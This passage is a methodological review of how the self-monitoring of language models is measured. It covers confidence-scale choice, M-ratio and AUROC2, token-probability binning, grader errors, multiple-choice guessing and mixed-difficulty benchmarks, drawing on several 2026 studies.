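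| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

All seven systems scored highest on the scale from 0 to 20, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which took only this part of the study. The gain over the 0–100 scale ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gain stayed the same for the two systems retested with more random sampling, and for GPT-5.2 with two other wordings of the prompt. Starting the scale at 20 made no significant difference, but starting it at 60 lowered every score. The systems' ratings crowded even closer to the top of the shorter range instead of spreading over it, and the middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3% of the range.

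Comparing scores from different scales can reverse a ranking. LLaMA-4-Scout's 0.83 on the 0–20 scale is higher than LLaMA-4-Maverick's 0.82 on the 0–100 scale, although Maverick scores higher whenever both use the same scale. Even when all the models use the same scale, the ranking can depend on which scale it is. Qwen3-235B ranks third of the six models on 0–100 but fifth on 60–100.

Unusual scales produced other problems. Changing the top of the scale from 100 to 97 lowered all six scores by 0.02. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a system's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range, and most ratings were still multiples of five. Dai and Wang suspect that systems favour numbers that are common in their training text. Results from two open-weight systems are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Multiples of five accounted for 92% and 94% of the combined probability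 of the five most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) on the 0–100 scale, but only 67% and 70% on the 0–20 scale.

The efficiency scores need more caution than the counts of favourite numbers because they are not standard M-ratios. Dai and Wang split the ratings at 90% or 95% of the way up the scale and put the type 2 hit and false-alarm rates into the formula for d′. Barrett and colleagues had shown that the result of this shortcut depends on how readily an observer gives high ratings. Dai and Wang also calculated the d′ in their ratio from the confidence ratings, whereas the standard M-ratio uses a d′ calculated from the answers alone.

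The fixed split could itself produce some of the differences between scales. The split is at 90% of each scale's range, so a rating of 95 counts as high on the 0–100 scale but low on the 60–100 scale, where it is only 87.5% of the way up. A system that kept writing 95 could therefore lose points even if it separated right answers from wrong ones equally well on both scales. On the 0–5 scale, only a 5 counts as high. The study is strong evidence that systems have different rating habits and that the scale affects this particular score, but weaker evidence that a properly fitted M-ratio would peak at 0–20 or change by the same amounts.

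### What two levels lose

The next table shows how large an effect crowding alone can have. Both systems answer 1,000 questions with d′ = 2, a neutral response criterion, and the same evidence about which answers are right. The first uses all five ratings as an ideal observer would. The second gives a 5 whenever the first does and a 4 otherwise.

| Rating | First system: right | First system: wrong | Second system: right | Second system: wrong |
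|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 92 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 191 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 191 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 150 | 5 | 682 | 158 |
| 5 | 159 | 1 | 159 | 1 |

A user of the first system could find 92 of the 159 errors by checking the 242 answers rated 1. The second system's ratings only show that the 160 answers rated 5 are nearly all correct. The other 840 answers contain almost all the errors, and their ratings don't indicate which to check first. AUROC2 is 0.78 for the first system and 0.59 for the second.

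Meta-d′ should still be about 2 for both systems, since the equations allow for a single, very strict confidence criterion. But the second system's estimate depends on the one wrong answer it rated 5. Its M-ratio is about 1.07 with one such answer, but would be 0.91 with two and 0.81 with three. The first system's estimate also draws on the errors it rated from 1 to 4, so one more confident mistake would change it less.

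Where the scale is divided into two levels also makes a big difference. If the second system had instead used one rating for the first system's 1 and 2, and another for 3, 4 and 5, its AUROC2 would be 0.72. Twenty-three wrong answers would have the higher rating, enough for a much steadier M-ratio. The number of levels a system uses is therefore a poor guide to how informative its ratings are.

### Token probabilities and the choice of bins

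Token probabilities avoid the crowding on round numbers, because they can take any value. Cacioli prefers them to written ratings partly for this reason. In a separate study, Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, used the average log-probability of the tokens in an answer:

confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p

Here L is the number of tokens and p is the probability the system assigned to each token, given the tokens before it. Dividing by L stops long answers from getting lower confidence merely for being long.

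Meta-d′ needs a limited number of rating levels, so the experimenter has to divide these values into bins. Fixed bins have equal widths, so each of ten bins would cover a tenth of the range. Quantile bins hold equal numbers of answers, so the first of ten would hold the least confident tenth. Cacioli tried both types, with 20 bins, on three small open-weight systems, using a version of d′ that allows for unequal spread to estimate how well token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones. On average, the choice of bins changed the estimate by 0.01 for the base version of Llama 3, 0.06 for the version trained to follow instructions, and 0.45 for Mistral. At low temperatures, which make a system's choice of words less random, Mistral's answers left many of the fixed bins nearly empty. Its estimates ranged from 1.68 to 2.15 with fixed bins, but only from 1.45 to 1.59 with quantile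 bins. The choice of bins could therefore have created or hidden a difference between systems, although it hardly affected the area under the ROC curve.

People's confidence ratings seem less sensitive to the binning method. Shekhar and Rahnev repeated their comparison of confidence models using six fixed bins and six quantile bins, and got nearly the same results.

Quantile bins remove metacognitive bias in one sense, because every system uses every confidence level equally often. But they do not give equally useful data for systems of unequal skill. Suppose two ideal observers, with d′ = 1 and d′ = 3, each answer 1,000 questions, and the top bin holds the fifth of each observer's answers given with the most confidence. That bin would contain about 26 errors for the weaker observer but only 0.06 on average for the stronger one, so the stronger observer's bin would nearly always have none.

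Written ratings often cannot be divided into quantiles. Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a rating of 100 to 68% of its answers, so the ratings cannot identify its most confident fifth. Splitting the ties at random would fill the bins, but the differences between them would be meaningless. The crowding of ratings at a few values also makes calibration scores depend on how the bins are chosen. Dai and Wang used the same GPT-5.2 ratings to calculate an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.082 with ten fixed bins and 0.051 with ten quantile bins. On the 0–20 scale, the two figures were much closer, at 0.054 and 0.048.

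Token probabilities also depend on settings that written ratings would hide. On trivia questions, Mistral's area under the ROC curve rose from 0.62 at the lowest temperature Cacioli tested to 0.76 at the highest. It also rose for the other two systems, while accuracy fell. The increase came from higher temperatures spreading out the probabilities of the systems' answers, not from the systems learning anything about their errors. A comparison therefore needs to report the temperature, and even the same temperature may affect two systems differently.

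Using token probabilities for every system would solve the round-number problem, but it would change what the comparison measures. If the same probabilities determine both the answer and the confidence, the M-ratio can be close to 1 by construction. Some companies provide only the text of an answer, so a comparison that includes their systems has to use written ratings.

### What equalising the ratings can repair

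Giving every system the same instructions does not make them use the confidence scale in the same way. Each system has its own threshold for how strong the evidence must be before it reports a 95, and its training may lead it to favour some numbers for reasons unrelated to the question. An experimenter can correct some of these differences afterwards.

One remedy is to merge each system's ratings into the levels that the coarsest system uses. If ratings 1 to 4 were merged for the first system in the table of counts, its AUROC2 would be 0.59, the same as the second system's, which would show that the gap came from how finely the two systems reported their confidence. However, the comparison would then ignore information that the first system gave its users.

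The recoding test helps check whether a difference in confidence bias explains a ranking. Suppose system A has an M-ratio of 0.80 and gives mostly high ratings, while the more cautious system B has 0.74. The experimenter can calculate a low-confidence and a high-confidence version of the M-ratio for each system. If A's low-confidence version is still above B's high-confidence version, the difference in bias is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If A drops to 0.75 and B rises to 0.79, the ranking is not secure. But the test requires regular use of at least three ratings, and Xue and colleagues had to exclude people who used fewer. It would also exclude a system that writes only 95 and 100, even though such systems are among those where checking for bias is most important.

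Recoding cannot recover a distinction that a system never expressed. If a system writes 95 after 800 answers, it may have had no better evidence for some answers than for others, or it may have had such evidence and written the same number anyway. Only new data, such as ratings of the same questions on another scale, can help separate these possibilities. In either case, a low AUROC2 correctly describes the ratings a reader sees, but it may be an unfair measure of the system's underlying self-monitoring.

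## Open-ended questions and grading errors

Any answer can be given a confidence rating, but the M-ratio only applies to tasks with two kinds of question and two possible answers, such as classifying sentences as positive or negative. Servajean and Servajean used tasks like this, but most tests of AI systems don't have this format. A trivia question such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" has one right answer and countless wrong ones, and a multiple-choice exam often has four options. Cacioli applied the M-ratio to trivia questions in March 2026, but by July had stopped using it for that purpose and corrected a serious error in how the answers were graded.

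### The missing second alternative

In the sentence task, d′ comes from comparing how often the system answers "positive" to positive sentences and to negative ones. The trivia question has a right answer, "Chicago", but there is no second kind of question for which "Chicago" would be the false alarm. The experimenter therefore cannot calculate a hit rate, false-alarm rate or response criterion, so there is no d′ to divide meta-d′ by.

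A program for fitting meta-d′ will still return a number if the experimenter substitutes right answers for positive sentences and wrong answers for negative ones. Confidence above the midpoint then counts as answering "positive", and the distance from the midpoint serves as the rating.

The table below does this for two invented systems that each answer 1,000 open questions and get 500 right. System A's confidence is a good guide to which answers are right, and system B's is a poor one.

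| | Lowest confidence | Low | High | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, right answers | 11 | 68 | 171 | 250 |
| System A, wrong answers | 250 | 171 | 68 | 11 |
| System B, right answers | 53 | 148 | 186 | 113 |
| System B, wrong answers | 113 | 186 | 148 | 53 |

System A's confidence is above the midpoint for 421 of its 500 right answers and 79 of its 500 wrong ones, which gives a "d′" of 2. Among those answers, 59% of the right ones and 14% of the wrong ones have the highest rating. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 would produce the same shares, so meta-d′ is also 2 and the M-ratio is 1. For system B, the same steps give a "d′" and a meta-d′ of 0.5, so the M-ratio is also 1. Yet the AUROC2 is 0.90 for A and 0.63 for B.

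The M-ratio doesn't reflect this difference because both of its parts now measure the distance between the confidence curves for right and wrong answers. In a real two-choice task, d′ is calculated from the answers alone, so it provides an independent standard for judging the ratings. Without that standard, the ratio stays near 1 however good or bad the monitoring is, though it can still move away from 1 by chance or because one curve is wider than the other.

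### Three versions of one study

Cacioli's study covered four open-weight systems with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma 2, and two versions of Llama 3, one of them trained to follow instructions. They answered factual questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, for a total of 224,000 trials. Confidence was the average log-probability of the words in each answer. The March version ranked the systems by M-ratio. These are its results on TriviaQA at the lowest and highest temperatures tested:

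| System | "d′", highest temperature | M-ratio, highest temperature | M-ratio, lowest temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3, base | 1.41 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3, instruction-trained | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.12 |
| Mistral | 1.60 | 0.85 | 0.99 |

Including two intermediate temperatures, the study had 16 M-ratios, all between 0.85 and 1.12 and averaging 0.97. The d′ column is another warning sign, because its values don't measure skill. Gemma 2 has the lowest d′ and Mistral the highest, but by the original grading Gemma 2 was the most accurate of the four models on these questions (60%) and Mistral the least (43%).

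By the third version, in July, Cacioli had dropped the M-ratio because meta-d′ is not properly defined for open questions. The values from the naive calculation had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the z-ROC slope, so they mostly reflected the relative widths of the two confidence curves. Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with a measure of how much information confidence carries about correctness, which doesn't require a two-way choice.

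The July version also corrected the grading. The original automatic grader had compared each answer with the answer key, and wordy answers often failed to match. It had marked wrong 53% of one system's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli checked the new grading against 1,830 human judgements. Regrading moved one of the four systems from first to third in the ranking.

Regrading also weakened the study's most striking result. Before regrading, the more accurate a system was, the less information its confidence carried, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. Even the original result was weaker evidence than it looked, because four systems can be ranked in only 24 orders. A perfect reversal has a 1 in 24 chance of arising by luck, and a correlation of −0.80 or lower has a 1 in 6 chance. Cacioli also notes that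 the systems made different errors, and some errors are harder to detect than others.

The information in the systems' confidence still differed by a factor of 1.98 after regrading. This difference matters for abstention, where a system answers only the questions it is most confident about. When Cacioli kept only the more confident half of each system's answers, accuracy by the original grading rose from 42.7% to 70.7% for Mistral, from 42.8% to 68.1% for the base version of Llama 3, and from 60.0% to 77.4% for Gemma 2.

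Skill also limits these gains, but it doesn't explain the gap. If Mistral's confidence had separated its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly, its top half would have been 85.4% right, a gain of 42.7 points. Gemma 2 could have gained 40 points. Mistral therefore achieved about two thirds of its possible gain, and Gemma 2 less than half. Gemma 2 would still be the better choice for someone who only wants correct answers, because its top half was more accurate. After regrading, the systems ranked in exactly the same order by information as by gain, while accuracy did not predict the gain.

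### How grading errors distort the score

A grader that misses right answers lowers measured accuracy, and it also mixes right answers in with the wrong ones. Suppose it misses them at random. A missed answer then has the same confidence, on average, as any other right answer, so comparing the two is a coin toss. If A is the true AUROC2 and w is the share of "wrong" answers that are really right, then

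measured AUROC2 = A − w × (A − 0.5)

A strong system has few real errors, so a few missed answers make up a large share of the total. The table shows the effect on three systems with a true AUROC2 of 0.80.

| True accuracy | Grader misses 2% of right answers | Grader misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 0.60 | 0.53 |

When systems share a grader and their confidence is equally informative, the strongest system appears to be the worst at monitoring itself. If a system is 99% accurate and the grader marks 2% of right answers wrong, two thirds of the system's apparent errors are right answers. Asking more questions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this bias.

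Right answers that the grader marks wrong can also raise the score, if they tend to have low confidence. Suppose a system gets 700 of 1,000 questions right. Half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones are wordy, and it always has low confidence in wordy answers and high confidence in short ones. Its confidence is unrelated to correctness, so the true AUROC2 is 0.5. If the grader rejects every wordy answer, the 350 answers it accepts all have high confidence, while 500 of the 650 it rejects have low confidence. The measured AUROC2 is then 0.88, because the right answers it wrongly rejects all have low confidence. Token probabilities are especially prone to this problem because length and phrasing affect them directly, even after averaging over the words.

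Many experimenters now have other AI systems do the grading, which helps with wordy answers. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the language knowledge behind early reading, grades answers by a majority vote of three systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The judges must accept differences in capitals, hyphens and spacing but never a synonym. During development, many systems kept giving the same unlisted synonym, and the researchers realized that the answer key lacked some valid answers.

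A majority vote cannot fix a gap like this. All three judges work from the same key under the same rule, so they would all reject the synonym. If the system was sure of its answer, as it should have been, the answer counts as a confident mistake, which lowers a self-monitoring score the most. Looking for answers that many systems agree on finds some of these gaps, but it would probably miss a valid answer that only the strongest system gives.

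*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* also records whether each answer was graded by pattern matching, by the judges, or by a fallback judge that reads multiple-choice replies in an unexpected format. An experimenter can use such a record to calculate AUROC2 separately for each grading method and see whether a system's score depends on how it formats its replies. A better check is to have people regrade a random sample of answers at every confidence level for every system. An overall error rate is enough to correct accuracy, but correcting AUROC2 requires knowing how the grading errors are distributed across confidence levels.

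### Work that relied on the early results

In the first version of the March results, the instruction-trained Llama 3 had its lowest M-ratio (0.79) on science and technology, so in April Cacioli trained it to show a larger difference in confidence between right and wrong science answers. The difference doubled, from 0.076 to 0.152, but meta-d′ did not improve, and none of the four preregistered predictions was confirmed.

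Cacioli's explanation was quantisation, which stores a system's parameters with fewer digits to save memory. The diagnosis had come from a compressed copy of the system, but the training used a 16-bit copy. On the same 3,000 questions, the M-ratio for arts and literature was 0.61 in the compressed copy and 1.54 in the 16-bit copy, while the M-ratio for geography was 1.21 in the compressed copy and 0.80 in the 16-bit copy. The two copies' rankings of the four subjects by M-ratio were unrelated, but their rankings by AUROC2 were identical.

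The experiment has the same problem as the March version, because its M-ratios also come from open questions. They were also unstable for other reasons. On science questions, "d′" was only 0.37 in one copy and 0.46 in the other. The M-ratio for arts and literature had nearly halved from 1.13 in the March version, even though that version used the same kind of compression and precision had not changed. Compression may affect self-monitoring, but these M-ratios are poor evidence for it. The stable AUROC2 ranking is more believable, although it covers only four subjects and the experiment predates the corrected grading.

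The July survey by Liu and colleagues also relies on the first version. It repeats the finding that AUROC2 and the M-ratio rank the four systems in opposite orders, and the recommendation to choose systems with a high M-ratio wherever people will act on a system's confidence. That would have been bad advice for these systems, because Mistral had the lowest M-ratio at the highest temperature and gained the most from abstention.

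Another claim in the survey is that training a system to follow instructions may harm its self-monitoring in science. The M-ratio for science and technology was 0.79 for the instruction-trained Llama 3 and 1.20 for the base version. On the information measure, science and technology is the weakest subject for all four systems, even the base version, whose M-ratio was highest there. The claim still has some support, because before the regrading the instruction-trained version also scored clearly lower than the base version on the information measure in science (0.162 against 0.240) and nearly as high in the other three subjects. But this evidence comes from one pair of systems and a faulty grader.

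Liu and colleagues also contrast M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 from token probabilities with 0.62 to 0.92 from written ratings. The higher range matches Cacioli's March values, which would have been near 1 however well the systems monitored themselves. The lower range matches the scores from the study of confidence scales described earlier, which used a different formula. So the contrast can't show that token probabilities are the more efficient kind of confidence. The survey calls the use of these measures on open answers unexplored, although Cacioli's results came from open answers.

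### Lucky guesses in multiple choice

Multiple-choice questions make grading much easier, but they let a system be right by luck. Suppose a system is fully confident when it knows the answer, and otherwise guesses at random and reports no confidence. Its self-monitoring is perfect, but some of its guesses are right, and these count against it as correct answers with low confidence.

| Share of answers known | AUROC2, two options | AUROC2, four options | AUROC2, open question |
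|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 |

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions lower AUROC2 most for the system that knows least, because it guesses most often. The M-ratio corrects for the same skill problem in two-choice tasks, but the standard version doesn't handle four options. A researcher can correct accuracy for guessing. For example, a score of 70% on four-option questions suggests that the system knew about 60% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the rest correctly. But this correction doesn't identify which answers were lucky guesses, so it can't fix AUROC2.

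In six experiments, psychologists asked American school pupils and undergraduates to solve four-option maths problems and rate their confidence. As expected, the better students' ratings separated right from wrong answers better in all six. The psychologists then simulated students who guessed when they didn't know the answer, but whose self-monitoring did not depend on their knowledge. Guessing alone produced a relationship between skill and measured self-monitoring about as strong as the real one, which was not significantly stronger in any of the six experiments.

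They then tested this directly by having a hundred people answer 120 general-knowledge questions. For each question, the computer randomly selected whether they typed an answer or picked one of two options. Confidence separated right from wrong answers better when people typed. In the two-option questions, people who knew more also had higher sensitivity on all three measures used. For typed answers, this relationship was much weaker and was significant on only one measure.

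Assuming pure guessing is a simplification, since people and AI systems can often rule out some of the options. If partial knowledge favours a wrong option, accuracy can even fall below chance at low confidence, as it did in an earlier study with five-option questions from an American college-entrance exam. In the maths experiments, the weakest third of the students got 24.6% right at their lowest confidence, almost exactly the 25% that guessing predicts, while the strongest third got 40%. Weak students therefore seem to have guessed more blindly than strong ones. AI systems may not guess in the same way, but experimenters can check by measuring their accuracy at the lowest confidence level.

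### Turning other questions into two-way choices

The simplest way to make the M-ratio usable is to rewrite the questions so that each has two options. Liu and colleagues describe one method, Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition, whose developers did this with multiple-choice questions before asking for confidence. The two kinds of question are then those with the right answer first and those with it second. A system that tends to pick the first option has a response bias, which d′ allows for. Rahnev's evidence that dividing by a predicted value removes most of the effect of skill also comes from two-choice tasks, so it applies better here than to open questions.

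The wrong option largely determines how hard a question is. In the general-knowledge experiment, the psychologists used people's most common mistakes as the wrong options. If an experimenter took the wrong options from one AI system's mistakes, the test would be harder for that system than for the others. Taking the same number from each system's mistakes would be fairer.

Two-option questions also leave fewer errors. A system that can answer 90% of questions without guessing makes 100 errors on 1,000 open questions but only about 50 on the two-option version, because it guesses half of the rest correctly. True-or-false statements help with this. "David Soul comes from Chicago" and "David Soul comes from Boston" are the two kinds of question that the equations need, and the system receives only one at a time.

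In signal detection theory, comparing two options is easier than judging one, because the system has two pieces of evidence. If the noise in the two is independent, d′ is √2 times as large for the comparison. A system with a d′ of 3 for single statements would get 93.3% of them right, making 67 errors in 1,000. On two-option questions it would get 98.3% right, making 17 errors in 1,000. True-or-false statements are therefore the better format for strong systems, because they produce more errors to analyse. An experimenter should still check whether the evidence varies more for true statements than for false ones, or the reverse, since a system may recognise true statements more consistently than it rejects false ones.

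Both formats change what the score measures. A system that can tell whether it has recognised a true statement may still be unable to tell whether a name it has just produced is invented. An M-ratio from true-or-false statements is therefore only indirect evidence of how far users can trust a system's confidence in its open-ended answers.

### Asking systems whether they know

A different approach keeps the open question and simplifies the rating. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, put each TriviaQA question to a system twice, in separate conversations. In one the system answered the question, and in the other it said yes or no to whether it knew the answer. They then calculated

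type 2 d′ = z(type 2 hit rate) − z(type 2 false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions to which the system said "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered ones. Liu and colleagues describe this measure as an estimate of meta-d′, but they don't fit an ideal observer or divide by skill. They use the shortcut that Barrett and colleagues had warned about, and its result depends on how readily a system says "yes".

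Park and colleagues also fine-tuned several small systems to better judge what they know. Their method makes many slightly altered copies of a system, scores each copy on answering correctly and on correctly judging whether it knows the answer, and moves the system towards the higher-scoring copies. The percentages of "yes" below follow from the rates they report.

| System | Accuracy | "Yes" when right | "Yes" when wrong | Type 2 d′ |
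|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, before fine-tuning | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, after fine-tuning | 51% | 71% | 31% | 1.02 |

The fine-tuned Qwen system, with 3 billion parameters, has the highest score, although it gets only about half the questions right. Park and colleagues point out that it surpasses the commercial systems. This does not show that it monitors itself better, because the score is not adjusted for skill. Lucky guesses matter little on open-ended questions, so the bias against weak systems in multiple choice mostly disappears, but a bias in their favour may replace it. A weak system's errors include many questions on obscure subjects, which it may easily recognise as beyond its knowledge, while a strong system's few errors are more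 likely to come from questions it had good reason to expect to get right.

Grading errors could also reverse the order of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the fine-tuned Qwen system, because Qwen leads by only 0.07. Suppose the grader wrongly marked just 2% of every system's right answers as errors, and the systems said "yes" to those questions as often as to their other right answers. More than a quarter of Claude's apparent errors would then be right answers, compared with 2% of Qwen's. Correcting for this would raise Claude's score from 0.95 to 1.26 and Qwen's from 1.02 to 1.05. There is no particular reason to think that the grader did make this many mistakes.

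The comparisons of one system before and after fine-tuning are more convincing. The smallest Qwen system, with 1.5 billion parameters, went from a type 2 d′ of 0.20 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 42.9% to 41.9%, so greater skill cannot explain the improvement. The improvement is also not just a change in how often the system says "yes", because AUROC2 rose for all three sizes of Qwen system that Park and colleagues tested when they used the probability of "yes" as a graded confidence rating.

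## Question sets of mixed difficulty

A system can get a good self-monitoring score just by detecting which questions are hard, without detecting which of its answers are wrong. Park and colleagues acknowledge that lowering confidence on difficult-looking questions can make a system more reliable without reflecting self-knowledge. Most tests of AI systems mix easy and hard questions, and a question that is hard for one system may be easy for another. This shortcut can therefore help two systems by very different amounts.

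### A good score without checking any answer

Suppose a system answers 500 easy and 500 hard two-choice questions, with 93.3% accuracy on the easy ones and 69.1% on the hard ones. It reports high confidence on every easy question and low confidence on every hard one, but within each group it cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

| | Easy half, all high confidence | Hard half, all low confidence |
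|---|---|---|
| Right | 467 | 346 |
| Wrong | 33 | 154 |

The system gives high confidence to 57% of its right answers and 18% of its wrong ones, so the pooled AUROC2 is 0.70. Within each half, every answer has the same rating, so the AUROC2 is only 0.5.

Dividing by skill doesn't solve the problem. With a neutral response criterion, the overall accuracy of 81.2% gives a d′ of 1.77. The ratings fit a meta-d′ of 1.72, so the M-ratio is 0.97. An ideal observer that answers the same mix of questions, and gives high confidence whenever the evidence lies more than one standard deviation from the response criterion, has an M-ratio of 1.02. This is only slightly higher than the M-ratio of a system that can't identify any of its errors.

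The M-ratio fails here because its equations use one pair of evidence curves for every question, so the difference between the two halves is counted as knowledge about individual answers. Pooling the halves also lowers the denominator, d′, which is 3 in one half and 1 in the other but 1.77 for the whole set, below the average of 2.

### Pooled difficulty levels in human experiments

The same thing happens with people. *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) reanalysed an experiment in which people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast, then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. A procedure called a staircase adjusted the difficulty to keep accuracy near 71%, lowering the contrast after two right answers in a row and raising it after every wrong one.

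Rahnev and Fleming calculated five scores for each of 31 people on each of three sets of trials: those at the person's most common contrast (122 trials on average), those at that contrast and its two neighbours (320), and all 500. Every score rose as the range of contrasts widened. The table compares the narrowest set with the widest.

| Score | Increase | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC2 | 0.034 | 0.57 |
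| Pearson correlation (phi) | 0.047 | 0.57 |
| Meta-d′ | 0.238 | 0.61 |
| M-ratio | 0.178 | 0.59 |
| Difference score | 0.253 | 0.63 |

Skill can't explain the increase, because d′ was about the same in all three sets. The number of trials can't explain it either, because random samples of equal size gave very similar results. The M-ratio rose by 0.178, slightly more than the 0.16 that the average human slope predicts for a change in accuracy from 69% to 93%.

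People who saw a wider range of contrasts also had larger increases in M-ratio (a correlation of 0.42). But people with lower M-ratios at the single contrast had also seen a wider range (−0.58), which may partly explain the first correlation, since a low starting score leaves more room for an increase. Rahnev and Fleming suggest that poor self-monitors may answer more erratically, which would make the staircase vary more, though they note that the cause could run the other way. If the worst self-monitors do gain the most, pooling hides some of the difference the researcher wants to measure.

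An earlier experiment, reported in *Sensory Noise Increases Metacognitive Efficiency* (Bang, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2019), separates two causes of the inflation. Twelve people judged the tilt of a pattern at three contrasts, with 4,200 trials each. The average M-ratios at the separate contrasts were 0.87, 0.84 and 0.81. Bang and colleagues then pooled trials from neighbouring contrasts, then from all three, and finally from only the lowest and highest. The M-ratio rose by an average of 0.048 with each step. A confidence model without metacognitive noise predicted a rise of 0.026 per step, because a mixture of bell curves is no longer a bell curve. So about half of the rise would occur even if an observer's confidence used all the evidence. Bang and colleagues attribute the rest to metacognitive noise, which has relatively less effect when the evidence itself varies more.

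### One benchmark, a different mix for each system

Giving two systems the same questions does not give them the same inflation. If a system has accuracy a₁ on the easy half and a₂ on the hard half, with an average of A, and follows the rule above, then

pooled AUROC2 = 0.5 + (a₁ − a₂) / [8 × A × (1 − A)]

The gap between the system's own two accuracies is what matters, and a given gap matters more when accuracy is high. The table shows four systems that answer the same two-choice questions. All four follow the same rule and have no information about their individual errors.

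| System | Easy half | Hard half | Pooled AUROC2 | Pooled M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 69.1% | 50% | 0.60 | 1.73 |
| Middling | 93.3% | 69.1% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Strong | 99% | 90% | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Strongest | 99% | 99% | 0.50 | 0 |

The strongest system gains nothing from the rule because its few errors are spread evenly over both halves. The weak system gets an M-ratio far above 1, which a researcher might take to mean that it gathers extra evidence after answering. On a harder benchmark, the weak system might guess on every question and gain nothing, while the strongest one would find half of the questions hard.

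Real benchmarks vary this much. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) divided the MATH set of competition problems by its five official difficulty levels, and error rates for three systems ranged from 3.7% to 74.8%. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on nine benchmarks. On AppWorld, where a system carries out tasks in simulated apps, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 25% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 80%.

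Benchmarks can also come close to an extreme mixture of very easy and very hard questions. *Knowing the Rules, Applying the Rules* (2026) tested six systems on Bazi, a traditional Chinese form of fortune-telling. On 45% of the questions all six were right, and on another 8% none were. Rahnev and Fleming describe the limiting case, in which half the stimuli are invisible and half are unmistakable. Everybody would report low confidence on the first half and high confidence on the second, and so would appear to have the same excellent metacognition.

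### Do systems judge the question or the answer?

The inflation depends on how well systems notice difficulty and how much they use it in their confidence ratings. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of a graduate economics exam, asked each system to rate the difficulty of every task without solving it. Accuracy was about 67% on each of the two quarters of tasks rated easiest, 59% on the third and 38% on the hardest. If those four groups served as confidence levels, AUROC2 would be about 0.62, even though the systems had not assessed any answers. The signal was weaker in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), where systems' difficulty ratings predicted their own errors with an AUROC of only about 0.55.

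In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) ran the most direct test of whether confidence is specific to each system. They asked 20 systems, before each attempt, whether they could answer a question correctly. The questions came from six benchmarks covering general knowledge, academic subjects, contracts, two levels of competition mathematics, and scientific programming. On five of the six, when a system succeeded with extra help, they also asked it whether it could have succeeded without that help.

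An ordinary correlation would understate how much the systems agree. Suppose two systems rank the questions identically by difficulty, but one says "yes" to 90% and the other to 30%. Their yes/no answers correlate at only 0.22. Moran and Whiting therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each system has a hidden, normally distributed level of confidence and says "yes" when that level exceeds its own threshold. It estimates the correlation between these levels, which is 1 in this example. They then used factor analysis to look for a few shared scales that could explain the correlations among all 20 systems.

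A single scale explained 55% of the variation on the general-knowledge questions (SQuAD) and 48% on the academic ones (MMLU-Pro). Moran and Whiting interpret this scale as a shared sense of difficulty, with systems differing mainly in how readily they say "yes". The evidence for a single scale is weaker on contracts, where the first scale explained 36% and a second explained 31%. Even on general knowledge, the second scale explained 29%, although systems that nearly always give the same answer can inflate this figure. The mathematics and programming data violated the method's assumptions, so Moran and Whiting treat those results as exploratory.

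They also compared systems in pairs to test whether a system that says it can answer a question does better on it than one that says it can't. They measured this with Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 when the difference in confidence is unrelated to the difference in performance. The average was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on the harder mathematics problems and 0.072 on the easier ones. When they compared only systems of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared on every benchmark except the easier mathematics. There it came mostly from pairs in which only one system had been trained in step-by-step reasoning. Systems with that training often solved the problem while deciding whether they could solve it.

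The shared scale was not a very good guide to actual difficulty either. On general knowledge, it correlated at 0.59 with a similar scale calculated from the systems' right and wrong answers. The correlation fell to 0.23 on questions where 10% to 90% of systems answered correctly and 10% to 90% said "yes". Some of this drop would occur anyway, because removing the extremes of two related quantities usually lowers their correlation. But the result also fits the idea that systems mostly recognise questions that nearly all or almost none of them can answer.

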